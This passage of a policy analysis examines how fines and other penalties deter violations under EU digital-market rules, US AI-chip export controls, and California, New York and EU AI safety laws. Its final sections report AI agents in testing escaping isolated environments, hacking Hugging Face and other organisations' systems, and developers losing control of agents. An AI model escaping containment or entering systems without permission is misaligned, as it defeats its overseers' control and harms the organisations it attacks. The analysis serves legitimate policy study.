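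The Commission can also make a later dispute easier to win by specifying what compliance requires. Apple had argued that the rule on outside offers was new and uncertain. In July 2026 the Commission gave Google binding instructions on giving rival AI services access to Android features and rival search engines access to its search data, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). If Google broke these instructions, it would find it hard to argue that its obligations were unclear. Google has appealed against the instructions and asked the General Court for interim relief, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026).

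### Tariff threats from the firm's home government

On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €460m for favouring its own services in search results and €430m for restricting developers on Google Play. President Trump responded the next day by promising an investigation under Section 301, a US trade law that allows tariffs against unfair foreign practices. Two days before the fines, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of Congress were calling for a similar investigation. Trump predicted that the EU would have to reverse the penalties entirely, and Google said it appreciated the administration's engagement (Mason, *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine*).

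Retaliation of this kind adds a lot to K, the regulator's cost of carrying out its threat. The EU sells roughly €500bn of goods a year to the United States. Raising the tariff on them from 15% to 20% would add €25bn a year in duties. American importers would pay the duties, but European exporters would lose sales or have to cut their prices. If the exporters bore even a fifth of the cost, they would lose €5bn a year, more than five times what Google was fined. Carmakers and food producers would lose money over a dispute about search results, and they would complain to their governments.

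In the contest model, the threat of retaliation by the firm's government lowers V_R, the regulator's gain from winning. If V_R falls from 10 to 5, the firm's chance of success rises from 91% to 95%, and its spending falls from 8.26 to 4.54. If the regulator expects retaliation to do more harm than winning is worth, it won't pursue the case.

But a public threat also raises R, what the Commission loses by backing down. If it withdrew a fine because of tariffs, every large American company would know that tariff threats can get a fine withdrawn. The dispute then resembles a game of chicken between two governments. Washington has its own reasons to hesitate, because tariffs raise prices for Americans and the two sides agreed in 2025 to cap most of them at 15%. Mason noted that Trump had carried out some earlier tariff threats and retreated from others. In late November 2026, four months after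 the promise, Townhall was still urging the president to formally open the investigation.

On 25 November the US Trade Representative proposed tariffs of up to 15% on European goods because of excess manufacturing capacity. According to The National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!*, the rate could rise to 20% if the United States judged consultations or the EU's existing commitments unsatisfactory. Although the proposal is not based on digital rules, it gives the EU another reason to avoid a quarrel with Washington.

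A company can raise K without its government's help by making its service worse. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model regulation, with AI in mind, as a game in which a government sets a rule, firms comply or evade it, the government tolerates the evasion or steps up enforcement, and a firm may then leave the market. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, said that compliance was forcing the company to remove popular features such as instant hotel prices, according to The Indian Express' *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine*. Google has not threatened to leave. If users blame the Commission for the lost features, enforcement becomes less popular, though rival booking sites may welcome it.

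### Whether the threats softened enforcement

Critics can question both the size and the timing of the fines. The campaign group EDRi, in *Commission slams Apple and Meta for breaching the Digital Markets Act* (2025), thought the first two fines were too low to guarantee a change in the companies' behaviour. The Commission opened its Apple and Google investigations on the same day, 25 March 2024, but took ten months to get from preliminary findings to a fine for Apple and 16 months for Google. Kirkwood (2026), in *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine*, mentions earlier reports that the Commission had held back because it feared Trump's reaction. A senior EU official denied that the timing had anything to do with tariffs.

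The Commission cited the newness of the DMA to explain its leniency toward Apple. It called the violation serious and said a fine must deter a company of Apple's size, but treated it as a mitigating circumstance that the decision was among the first under the law. It also noted that the violation had lasted only about 13 months.

That explanation is weaker for Google. By July 2026 the DMA had applied to the company for more than two years, yet each of its two fines was only about 0.11% of turnover, slightly less than Apple's 0.14%. If novelty had been the main reason for restraint in 2025, the percentage should have risen. But the Commission had another reason to be lenient, because Google was already making changes. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) credits Google with "substantial progress" on some search results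 and says it had already changed its terms on Google Play. A redesign in progress could also explain some of the delay.

The Commission kept enforcing its rules. Macfarlanes noted that some observers had expected American pressure to stop it from fining Apple or Meta, but it fined both. In September 2025 it also fined Google €2.95bn under ordinary competition law for favouring its own advertising technology, and Trump again threatened a Section 301 investigation. That fine was more than three times Google's later DMA fines. The DMA gives the Commission more freedom to set a low fine, because it has to consider only the gravity, duration and recurrence of the violation and need not estimate its effects.

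The Commission imposed no DMA fines before Trump returned to office in 2025, so there is no earlier baseline from which to judge how large these fines would have been without the threats. The record is more consistent with a Commission that kept its fines low and pressed for changes in conduct than with one that backed down. Some of that restraint was probably political, but a regulator that wanted compliance without years of argument over money might have done much the same.

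The case against X leaves more room for doubt. The Commission fined X partly because anyone could buy a blue tick marking an account as "verified". Hancock's *EU akzeptiert Plan von Musks X zur Einhaltung digitaler Vorschriften* (2026) reports that X has since relabelled those accounts "Premium". In July 2026 the Commission also accepted X's plan to open its advertising records and public data to scrutiny. The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance* reports that the board that helps coordinate DSA enforcement had called the plan insufficient. The Commission clarified several points, gave X six months to carry out the plan and required an independent audit afterwards.

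In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) reports that users of Grok, the AI chatbot on X, had it alter photographs of real people in late 2025 and early 2026, and that it produced at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. Vergnolle argues that if the European Commission cannot enforce the Act effectively in this case, it has little hope of doing so for more disputed kinds of content. Few governments would want to defend such images, so threatening tariffs in response to enforcement should be harder to justify here than in a dispute over app-store fees.

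## US export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and of the machines that make them, mainly to stop China from using them for weapons, spying and powerful AI models. The maximum fine for an illegal export depends on the value of the sale, whereas the EU's fines on technology platforms depend on the company's turnover. Tying the fine to the sale makes it easy to calculate how often the government must catch sellers to deter them. It is much harder to establish how often the government does catch them, because chips are small, valuable and easy to resell.

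### What the law covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces US controls on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. An exporter needs a BIS licence to send advanced AI chips to China, or to a company headquartered there, wherever it will use them. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and institutions that it considers a security risk. A supplier generally needs a licence to send them anything the rules cover, even ordinary parts.

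The controls change often. In January 2026 the government began reviewing licence applications for some advanced chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). In November it tightened the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for chips going to foreign data centres that would rent out large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires a licence for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on.

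The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists the maximum penalties in its legal guide, *Penalties*. BIS can fine a violator up to $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A criminal court can add up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1m per violation. BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which bars it from every transaction the rules cover and bars other businesses from taking part in those transactions with it. After a criminal conviction, the denial can last ten years.

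### How often the government must catch a seller

Suppose a seller's profit is a share m of the sale price. Measured in units of the sale price, the gain from violation (G) is m and the maximum fine (L) is 2. The deterrence condition is then

2p > m, so p > m/2.

A seller who makes a 40% profit on a sale complies if the chance of punishment is above 20%. The size of the sale makes no difference, and the same is true under the similar maximum fine for breaking economic sanctions. A bill in Congress, H.R. 5853, would raise the maximum fine to four times the value of the sale. That would lower the required chance of punishment to a quarter of the profit margin, or 10% for the same seller.

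The bill would also raise the fixed amount to $1.2m, according to the Office of Congressman Keith Self's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (2025). The fixed amount now matters only for sales below about $187,000, since twice the value is larger for any sale above that. These small sales are already the easiest to deter. A $30,000 sale at a 40% profit earns $12,000 and exposes the seller to a $374,474 fine, so a 3.2% chance of punishment is enough to deter it.

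David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, told a House subcommittee that the maximum fines are "not enough to punish and deter bad actors". He compared them with the fines for illegal arms exports, which can reach about $1.2m per violation (Peters, 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). That comparison concerns the fixed-dollar maximum, so it has little bearing on the largest cases. The law already allows a $200m fine on a $100m shipment, and only a higher multiple of the shipment's value would change that seller's calculation.

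BIS usually settles for less than the maximum penalty, often much less. For each company, the table shows the detection rate that would deter a seller with a 40% profit if it expected the same treatment.

| | Value of goods | Fine | Fine as share of value | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries, 2024 | $17.1m | $0.5m | 3% | Impossible |
| Exyte, January 2026 | $2.85m | $1.5m | 53% | 76% |
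| Applied Materials, February 2026 | $126m | $252.5m | 200% | 20% |

Supply Chain Dive reports that GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, was fined. A seller that expected the same treatment would violate the rules even if punishment were certain, as long as its profit was above 3% of the price. The three cases differ in seriousness. Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty On German Company* explains that Exyte, the German company, reported itself, and that the goods were ordinary parts such as flowmeters that needed a licence only because of who was buying them. Still, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that too many businesses had treated export controls as "a cost of doing business", according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. Some of these fines were low enough that a profit-seeking firm could reasonably see the controls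 that way.

### Large companies, individuals and shell companies

A large exporter can lose more than a fine. Suppose a company would gain $50m from an illegal sale worth $125m and would be fined $250m if punished. The fine alone deters it when p, the probability of punishment, is above 20%. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that BIS would respond to the violation by denying the company's export privileges, which would cost it $10bn. That adds $500m to L, the expected loss if punished, and lowers the threshold for p to 6.7%. If the company would also lose $250m because customers and investors trusted it less, the threshold would fall to 5%.

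A shell company exists mainly on paper, with no reputation and few assets. Its owners can close it when investigators arrive, so increasing its fine makes no difference. This is an extreme form of Shavell's judgment-proof problem. The government can still seize goods it finds in time, but otherwise it has to pursue the people behind the company.

Prison is the main threat to people who smuggle chips. In fiscal 2025, investigations by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) led to 65 convictions and 2,668 months of prison, an average of 41 months per conviction, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Suppose a trader would earn $5m from a shipment and would give up $2m to avoid each year in prison. A 41-month sentence would be equivalent to losing about $6.8m, so deterrence would require a 73% chance of punishment. The maximum sentence of 20 years would be equivalent to losing $40m,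 so deterrence would require only a 12.5% chance. The 41-month average is a poor guide to what a chip smuggler would get, because it includes companies, which cannot go to prison, and other crimes, such as smuggling guns to Mexico.

Longer prison sentences may also deter less than this arithmetic implies. People tend to care less about a year in prison if it is a decade away, and Becker's model predicts that people who enjoy risk respond more to a higher chance of punishment than to a harsher punishment. Someone living in a country that won't extradite suspects to the United States can ignore the length of the sentence.

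The November 2026 rule adds a threat against governments. BIS will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tougher licensing. Unlike a shell company, a country cannot disappear, and its police can reach people whom American agents cannot. But the harm to the United States from carrying out the threat (K) is larger, since trade restrictions on a country like Singapore would hurt American companies and strain a useful relationship.

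### The Applied Materials settlement

Applied Materials, a Californian company, makes chipmaking machines. In September 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told the company that it needed a licence for certain shipments to SMIC, a large Chinese chipmaker, and in December BIS put SMIC on the Entity List. According to Mondaq, Applied committed 56 violations between November 2020 and July 2022 by sending or trying to send equipment to SMIC from South Korea, where a subsidiary had finished and tested machines partly built in Massachusetts. The equipment was worth about $126m. In February 2026 Applied agreed to pay $252.5m, the legal maximum. This was the agency's second-highest penalty ever, according to BIS's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026).

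Applied Materials (2026) attributed the shipments to a misunderstanding of the rules. Its staff had applied a legal test that is not in the export regulations and concluded that the work in South Korea turned the machines into foreign products. BIS rejected that reasoning and pointed to internal company messages about delays, the risk that BIS would refuse a licence, and the danger of losing SMIC to competitors. These explanations could both be true, because a company that wants to keep a major customer has a motive to accept a convenient reading of the law without checking it carefully. The messages also suggest that Applied Materials stood to gain future business with SMIC as well as the profit on these machines.

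The penalty was about 0.9% of the $28.4bn in revenue that Applied Materials reported for fiscal 2025, or roughly three days of sales. That is several times the share of turnover that Apple, Meta or Google paid in the EU's digital markets cases. At the company's gross margin of 48.7% (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making its products), the shipments earned about $61m, a quarter of the fine, so a 24% chance of detection would have been enough to deter them. At the operating margin of 29.2%, which also subtracts research and overheads, a 15% chance would have been enough. The gross margin is probably the better guide to a few extra sales, because the company would have paid for most of its research anyway.

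Delay weakened the penalty because Applied paid it more than four years after a typical shipment. If the company discounts future payments by 10% a year, the fine was worth about two-thirds of its face value at the time of the sales, which raises the detection rate needed to deter violations from 24% to about 37%. Faster cases would therefore deter better without a larger fine. Another bill, H.R. 8202, would give BIS ten years to bring a case, which would let it punish more old violations but would not make it act faster.

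The settlement also included a three-year denial of export privileges, which BIS suspended as long as Applied pays the fine, completes two audits of its China business and meets the other terms. A Mondaq article calls such a denial "effectively the death penalty" for a company so dependent on exports. Enforcing it would also harm the United States, because Applied employs many Americans and supplies chipmakers in friendly countries. BIS would be reluctant to do so, just as governments imposing economic sanctions are often reluctant to punish their own exporters.

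A suspended penalty can work despite that reluctance if obeying is cheap. Applied earns about $8.3bn a year in operating profit. If the order cost it half of that for three years, it would lose about $12bn, so even a 3% chance that BIS would activate the order makes it worthwhile to pay $252.5m. The audits cost far less. BIS can also modify the suspension instead of ending it, which might let it respond more mildly to a minor breach, much as New York's regulator suspended only part of BNP Paribas's dollar business. The audits may do more for future compliance than the order, because they make it harder to hide another illegal shipment to China.

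### The enforcement record

BIS's annual report puts its civil and criminal penalties at about $16m in 2024 and $324m in 2025, roughly a twentyfold rise. A few large cases account for much of the increase. Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip-design software, paid a civil penalty of $95m for exports to Chinese parties on the Entity List. That was almost nine-tenths of the $108m in civil penalties for 2025. Cadence also pleaded guilty to a crime, and its penalties and forfeitures came to $140m in all.

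In fiscal 2025 BIS completed 53 administrative enforcement actions and 1,840 end-use checks, in which officials investigate who receives American goods and how they use them. The checks covered every kind of controlled product and took place in 73 countries, an average of about 25 per country. BIS also sent 455 warning letters, seized goods 232 times and issued 29 denial orders after criminal convictions. These figures aren't enough to determine p, because nobody knows how many violations went undetected.

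Peters testified that BIS's enforcement arm received $87m in fiscal 2025 and brought in about $278m in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. The figures support the case for a larger budget but are a poor measure of deterrence, because an agency that deterred every violation would collect nothing. Peters also said resources were "spread thin", although Congress had recently given BIS more money. Lokmat Times' *US House of Representatives backs sweeping security curbs on China* (2026) puts BIS's total funding for fiscal 2026 at $235m, after an increase of $44m. For 2027 the president has asked Congress to raise the enforcement budget from $122m to $301m and add 370 staff.

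Penalties deter honest mistakes only if companies know the rules. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) warns that government training and outreach have slowed while fines have risen. BIS says it answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, more than the year before. The increase could mean either that BIS is helpful or that companies are confused. In June 2026, BIS fined the German manufacturer Bosch about $36m and found that the company's small American compliance team had lacked the expertise to deal with a new rule. A larger possible fine gives a company like Bosch reason to hire more lawyers, even if it never intended to break the law.

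### Chip-smuggling cases

In the largest case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people, including a co-founder and board member of Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to illegally export $2.5bn of the company's servers to China. That is about 29 times BIS's enforcement budget for fiscal 2025. In October prosecutors charged the owner of a Californian technology company with smuggling more than $300m of servers, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026). Both cases rest on allegations that the defendants can contest in court.

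Estimates of the total value of smuggled chips are rough. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1bn of Nvidia chips had reached China illegally in three months. Senator Mike Rounds's office says reports have identified at least eight smuggling networks with transactions above $100m each. If smuggling had continued for two years at the pace the Financial Times found, it would have totaled $8bn, and the two indictments would cover about a third of that. This would be a respectable detection rate, but the true total could easily be half or double that amount, and an indictment does not guarantee punishment.

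Nvidia, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, has changed its account of chip smuggling. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. In December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly taken part and blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

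The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, has raised doubts about how much the enforcer has at stake. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) summarises a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and a transfer to prosecutors can make a case more serious because they can seek prison sentences. But Commerce did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, after the case had become a political scandal. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says the company has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and is still investigating.

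The government also has commercial and diplomatic reasons to relax the controls. By May 2026 Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. In autumn 2025 it extended its restrictions to companies that listed parties own. Within two months it suspended the change for a year because of trade talks with China. China's ability to retaliate adds to K for the US government, as American tariffs do for the European Commission.

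### Rewards for informants

Someone inside a company often knows where its goods are going long before BIS does. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay informants between 10% and 30% of the fines that BIS collects with their help, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. It would also protect them from dismissal. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill by 43 votes to 1, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The Treasury offers informants the same percentages in sanctions cases. Under the Senate bill, an informant in a case like Applied's would receive between $25m and $76m.

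The reward is much less attractive when the violator is a shell company, because a whistleblower entitled to 30% of the fine gets nothing if the fine goes unpaid. The scheme should therefore work best against large firms, which already have the most to lose. Paying a fixed minimum for tips that lead to a seizure or conviction would strengthen the incentive to report other violators. The Senate bill would use export-control fines to create a fund that could in principle finance such payments.

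Staffing is another limit. The bill would require BIS to open a formal investigation within 60 days of any credible report, but Kessler says its investigators already have more cases and leads than they can handle. Tips raise p only if BIS follows them up, so the rewards would work better if BIS also got the extra posts in the president's budget.

### Checking where chips are

Nvidia earns the same from a chip whether the buyer keeps it in Malaysia or sends it on to China, and it breaks the law only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the chip would go to China. A manufacturer therefore has little financial reason to look closely at its customers' customers. Looking may lose it a sale, and it may also learn something that makes the next sale illegal.

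The Chip Security Act seeks to make location checks compulsory and to require manufacturers to report suspected diversion. In one method, a server at a known location sends a signal to a chip and measures how long the chip takes to reply with proof of its identity. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. A slow reply proves less, because the network may be busy. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is roughly where it should be, but it cannot find a missing one.

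Even so, BIS could use it to decide where to send its few inspectors. Suppose 1,000 foreign buyers include 20 who pass chips on to China, and BIS can inspect 100 of them. If it chose at random, it would catch two of the 20, a detection rate of 10%. If location checks flag 18 of the 20 and 5% of the honest buyers, BIS can inspect all 67 flagged buyers and catch 18, or 90%. If the checks flag 20% of honest buyers instead, BIS can inspect only 100 of the 214 flagged buyers and would catch about eight, or 42%. Both rates are well above the 20% that would deter a seller with a 40% profit, provided that the fine falls on someone who can pay it.

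*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that Nvidia and other members of an industry group objected that tracking was untested and perhaps technically infeasible. That objection is now hard to sustain, because on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its own software, which can track the location of chips for government audits. Huang told the Senate committee in a written statement, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that "no company alone can stop smuggling". This is true, but it also supports the reporting duty that the bill would impose.

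A better objection is that the bill could create new compliance costs for Nvidia, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* notes. Foreign customers might also dislike chips that report their location to an American company, and some could switch to other suppliers. A House committee took account of such concerns in March 2026, when it approved a version by 42 votes to none. That version did not require tracking technology or a remote off switch, accepted companies' existing security practices and let the commerce secretary waive some of the rules, as ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports. The version now before Congress is stricter, but it would let Commerce accept inventory monitoring in place of location tracking, and monitoring that relies on the buyer's own records would be much easier to falsify.

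### The bills before Congress in December 2026

In 2025 Nvidia led the lobbying that got the Gain AI Act removed from the annual defence bill. The Act would have given American buyers first claim on Nvidia's chips. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored it, says the company spent $5m and hired dozens of lobbyists. In the three months to October 2026, Nvidia made $2.4bn from sales of less advanced chips to China and the surrounding region, so restrictions could cost it far more than lobbying on that scale. The Megaspeed affair has since made it harder for politicians to take Nvidia's side, and the company now says it is open to limits on exports to American adversaries.

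On 3 December congressional leaders finished clearing three measures for the next defence bill, which Congress has not yet passed. They are the Chip Security Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their equivalents to China for at least 18 months; and the Match Act, which would restrict foreign sales of chipmaking equipment. H.R. 5853, with its fourfold fine, is not among them, although the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 44 votes to none in April.

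A ban on sales makes smuggling more profitable, because Chinese buyers who cannot get chips legally will pay more for illegal ones. If a smuggler buys a chip for $30,000 and sells it for $60,000, half of the price is profit, and a fine of twice the sale price deters smuggling when the chance of being fined, p, is above 25%. If a ban pushes the price to $90,000, two-thirds is profit and the threshold rises to 33%. A fine of four times the sale price would lower the threshold to 17%, at least for a smuggler who could pay it.

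## AI safety laws in California, New York and the European Union

Export controls limit who can buy the chips used to train powerful AI models. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that apply to the companies training the models, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude). The two American laws rely on fines that these companies could pay with a few minutes' revenue. The EU can impose much larger fines and keep a model off its market.

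### What the laws require

California enacted its law, SB 53, in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) applies to "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Most duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500m. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1bn of damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control.

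The developer must also publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It may not mislead the public about these risks or retaliate against safety staff who report them. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1m per violation.

Because each developer writes its own framework, it partly decides what counts as a violation. The state could fine a company that promised three months of outside testing and stopped after two, but not one that promised only a week and did so. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A developer with a more efficient training method could also build an equally capable model while staying below the computing threshold. From 2027, a state department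 must recommend updates to the definition every year.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum fine is $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. The bill also creates a developer-funded office within the Department of Financial Services to administer the law. The department once threatened BNP Paribas's New York licence.

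A large developer will need to file a disclosure statement with that office before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement covers the company's owners and contact details but not the safety of its models, so the requirement is not a safety licence. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most capable models must also notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. *Article 101* of the Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and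 the Commission can fine a developer that ignores the request.

### Fines compared with revenue

The writer Benjamin Todd put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue at an annual rate of $100bn by July 2026. The table shows how long a developer with half that revenue, $50bn a year, would take to earn the amount of each maximum fine.

| Law | Maximum fine | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1m per violation | 10 minutes |
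| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3m | 32 minutes |
| EU AI Act | $1.5bn (3% of turnover) | 11 days |

Both states had considered heavier fines. California reduced its maximum from $10m to $1m, according to a California Legislature analysis, and New York reduced its two maximums from $10m and $30m to $1m and $3m, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The reductions made less difference than their size suggests, because the developer in the table would earn $10m in under two hours.

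Deterrence depends on the gain from a violation, G. Suppose a new model would add 10% to the developer's revenue, or about $13.7m a day, and the developer could release it 60 days sooner by skipping safety tests that its framework requires. The developer would gain $822m, ignoring the cost of running the model. A $1m fine can't deter it even if punishment is certain. The largest European fine, $1.5bn, deters it if the chance of punishment, p, is above 55%. But if the model would add 20% to revenue, the gain is $1.64bn, and the European fine is also too small even if punishment is certain.

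Fast growth makes the problem worse, because the EU bases its maximum fine on turnover in the previous financial year. If the company earned $20bn last year and is earning $50bn now, the maximum fine is $600m, less than the $822m it would gain.

The state fines are better suited to duties that cost little. If a safety report costs $200,000 in staff time, a $1m fine deters a company from skipping it whenever p is above 20%. Anyone can see that a report is missing from a website, so p could be much higher. A court might count many violations in one case, but even 80 violations would raise the maximum fine to only $80m, or 14 hours' revenue.

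Outsiders who suspect a violation have to persuade the attorney general to act. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and that OpenAI disputed this. The group could not take the claim to court itself.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to be isolated from the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test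 models it knew were dangerous.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the complaint's two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms or endangers a large part of the community. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

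OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had strengthened its safeguards since the attack and published technical and independent reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Neither claim is brought under SB 53 itself, perhaps because the law defines a critical safety incident so narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A company could lose control of hundreds of agents without having to report it under these definitions. SB 53's ban on misleading statements might still apply.

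The older laws also allow stronger remedies. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Each would owe only $200,000 if the court counted one violation per incident, but $2.5bn if it counted one for each of a million misled customers. The state also wants disgorgement, which would require OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

Disgorgement has the advantage of growing with the gain. If the company must return G and also pay a fine F, it complies when

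p × (G + F) > G.

Disgorgement alone never deters a company that has any chance of escaping punishment, because without a fine, the probability of punishment, p, would have to be above 1. With a gain of $822m and an additional fine of $200m, p would have to be above about 80%. Working out how much profit came from unsafe testing would also be difficult, since the same research may contribute to many products.

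The most important remedy may be a court order requiring OpenAI to test its models safely. The order would govern the company's future conduct, and a judge could enforce it.

California has a lot to lose from harming its AI companies. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366bn of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta still sued OpenAI, but he asked for safer testing rather than closure, which keeps K, the cost of carrying out the threat, fairly low. Voters also elect the attorney general separately from the governor, who has to balance the budget.

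The state may have trouble getting evidence. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If a company can hide a violation by withholding records, p falls and every penalty deters less. The EU's law addresses this by setting the same maximum fine of 3% for withholding information or refusing access to a model as for breaking the safety rules.

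### The European Commission and the research exemption

Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that a testing partner had misconfigured an environment, giving Claude access to the real internet instead of a simulation. In October 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, and received their answers on 24 November. It plans to open formal proceedings in December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. It has said publicly only that it is assessing the replies.

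Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service, so some think it doesn't apply to models still in testing. A Commission official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes from the test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

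Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had argued before the inquiries that the exemption ends when a company starts using a system internally, even if it never sells it. On that reading, a developer whose staff already rely on a model could not describe all their work with it as research. Bloomberg's sources suggested treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment instead. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks that arise from developing them, and this requirement would have little effect if the exemption covered all development.

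The facts may also weaken OpenAI's case for the exemption. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the July test involved two models, one of them unreleased. If the other was already on the market, it would be harder to argue that the test took place before release.

Under the official's interpretation, the Commission can punish an escape but not the poor containment that leads to it. Suppose poor containment creates a 5% chance each year of an escape that affects Europe, and half of such escapes bring the maximum fine of $1.5bn. The expected penalty is $37.5m a year, so a developer will rush its tests if doing so saves more than that. If the Act covered testing itself, inspectors could penalise poor containment before anything escaped, but regulators would then supervise a great deal of harmless research.

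A developer that took proper care should not be fined, because the European Commission can fine only intentional or negligent infringements. A company can appeal a fine to the Court of Justice, but appealing is risky because the court can increase the fine as well as reduce or cancel it.

### Why stopping a release deters more than a fine

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the EU to stop a developer from putting a model on the market even if the EU has not yet opened formal proceedings. It needs only preliminary evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

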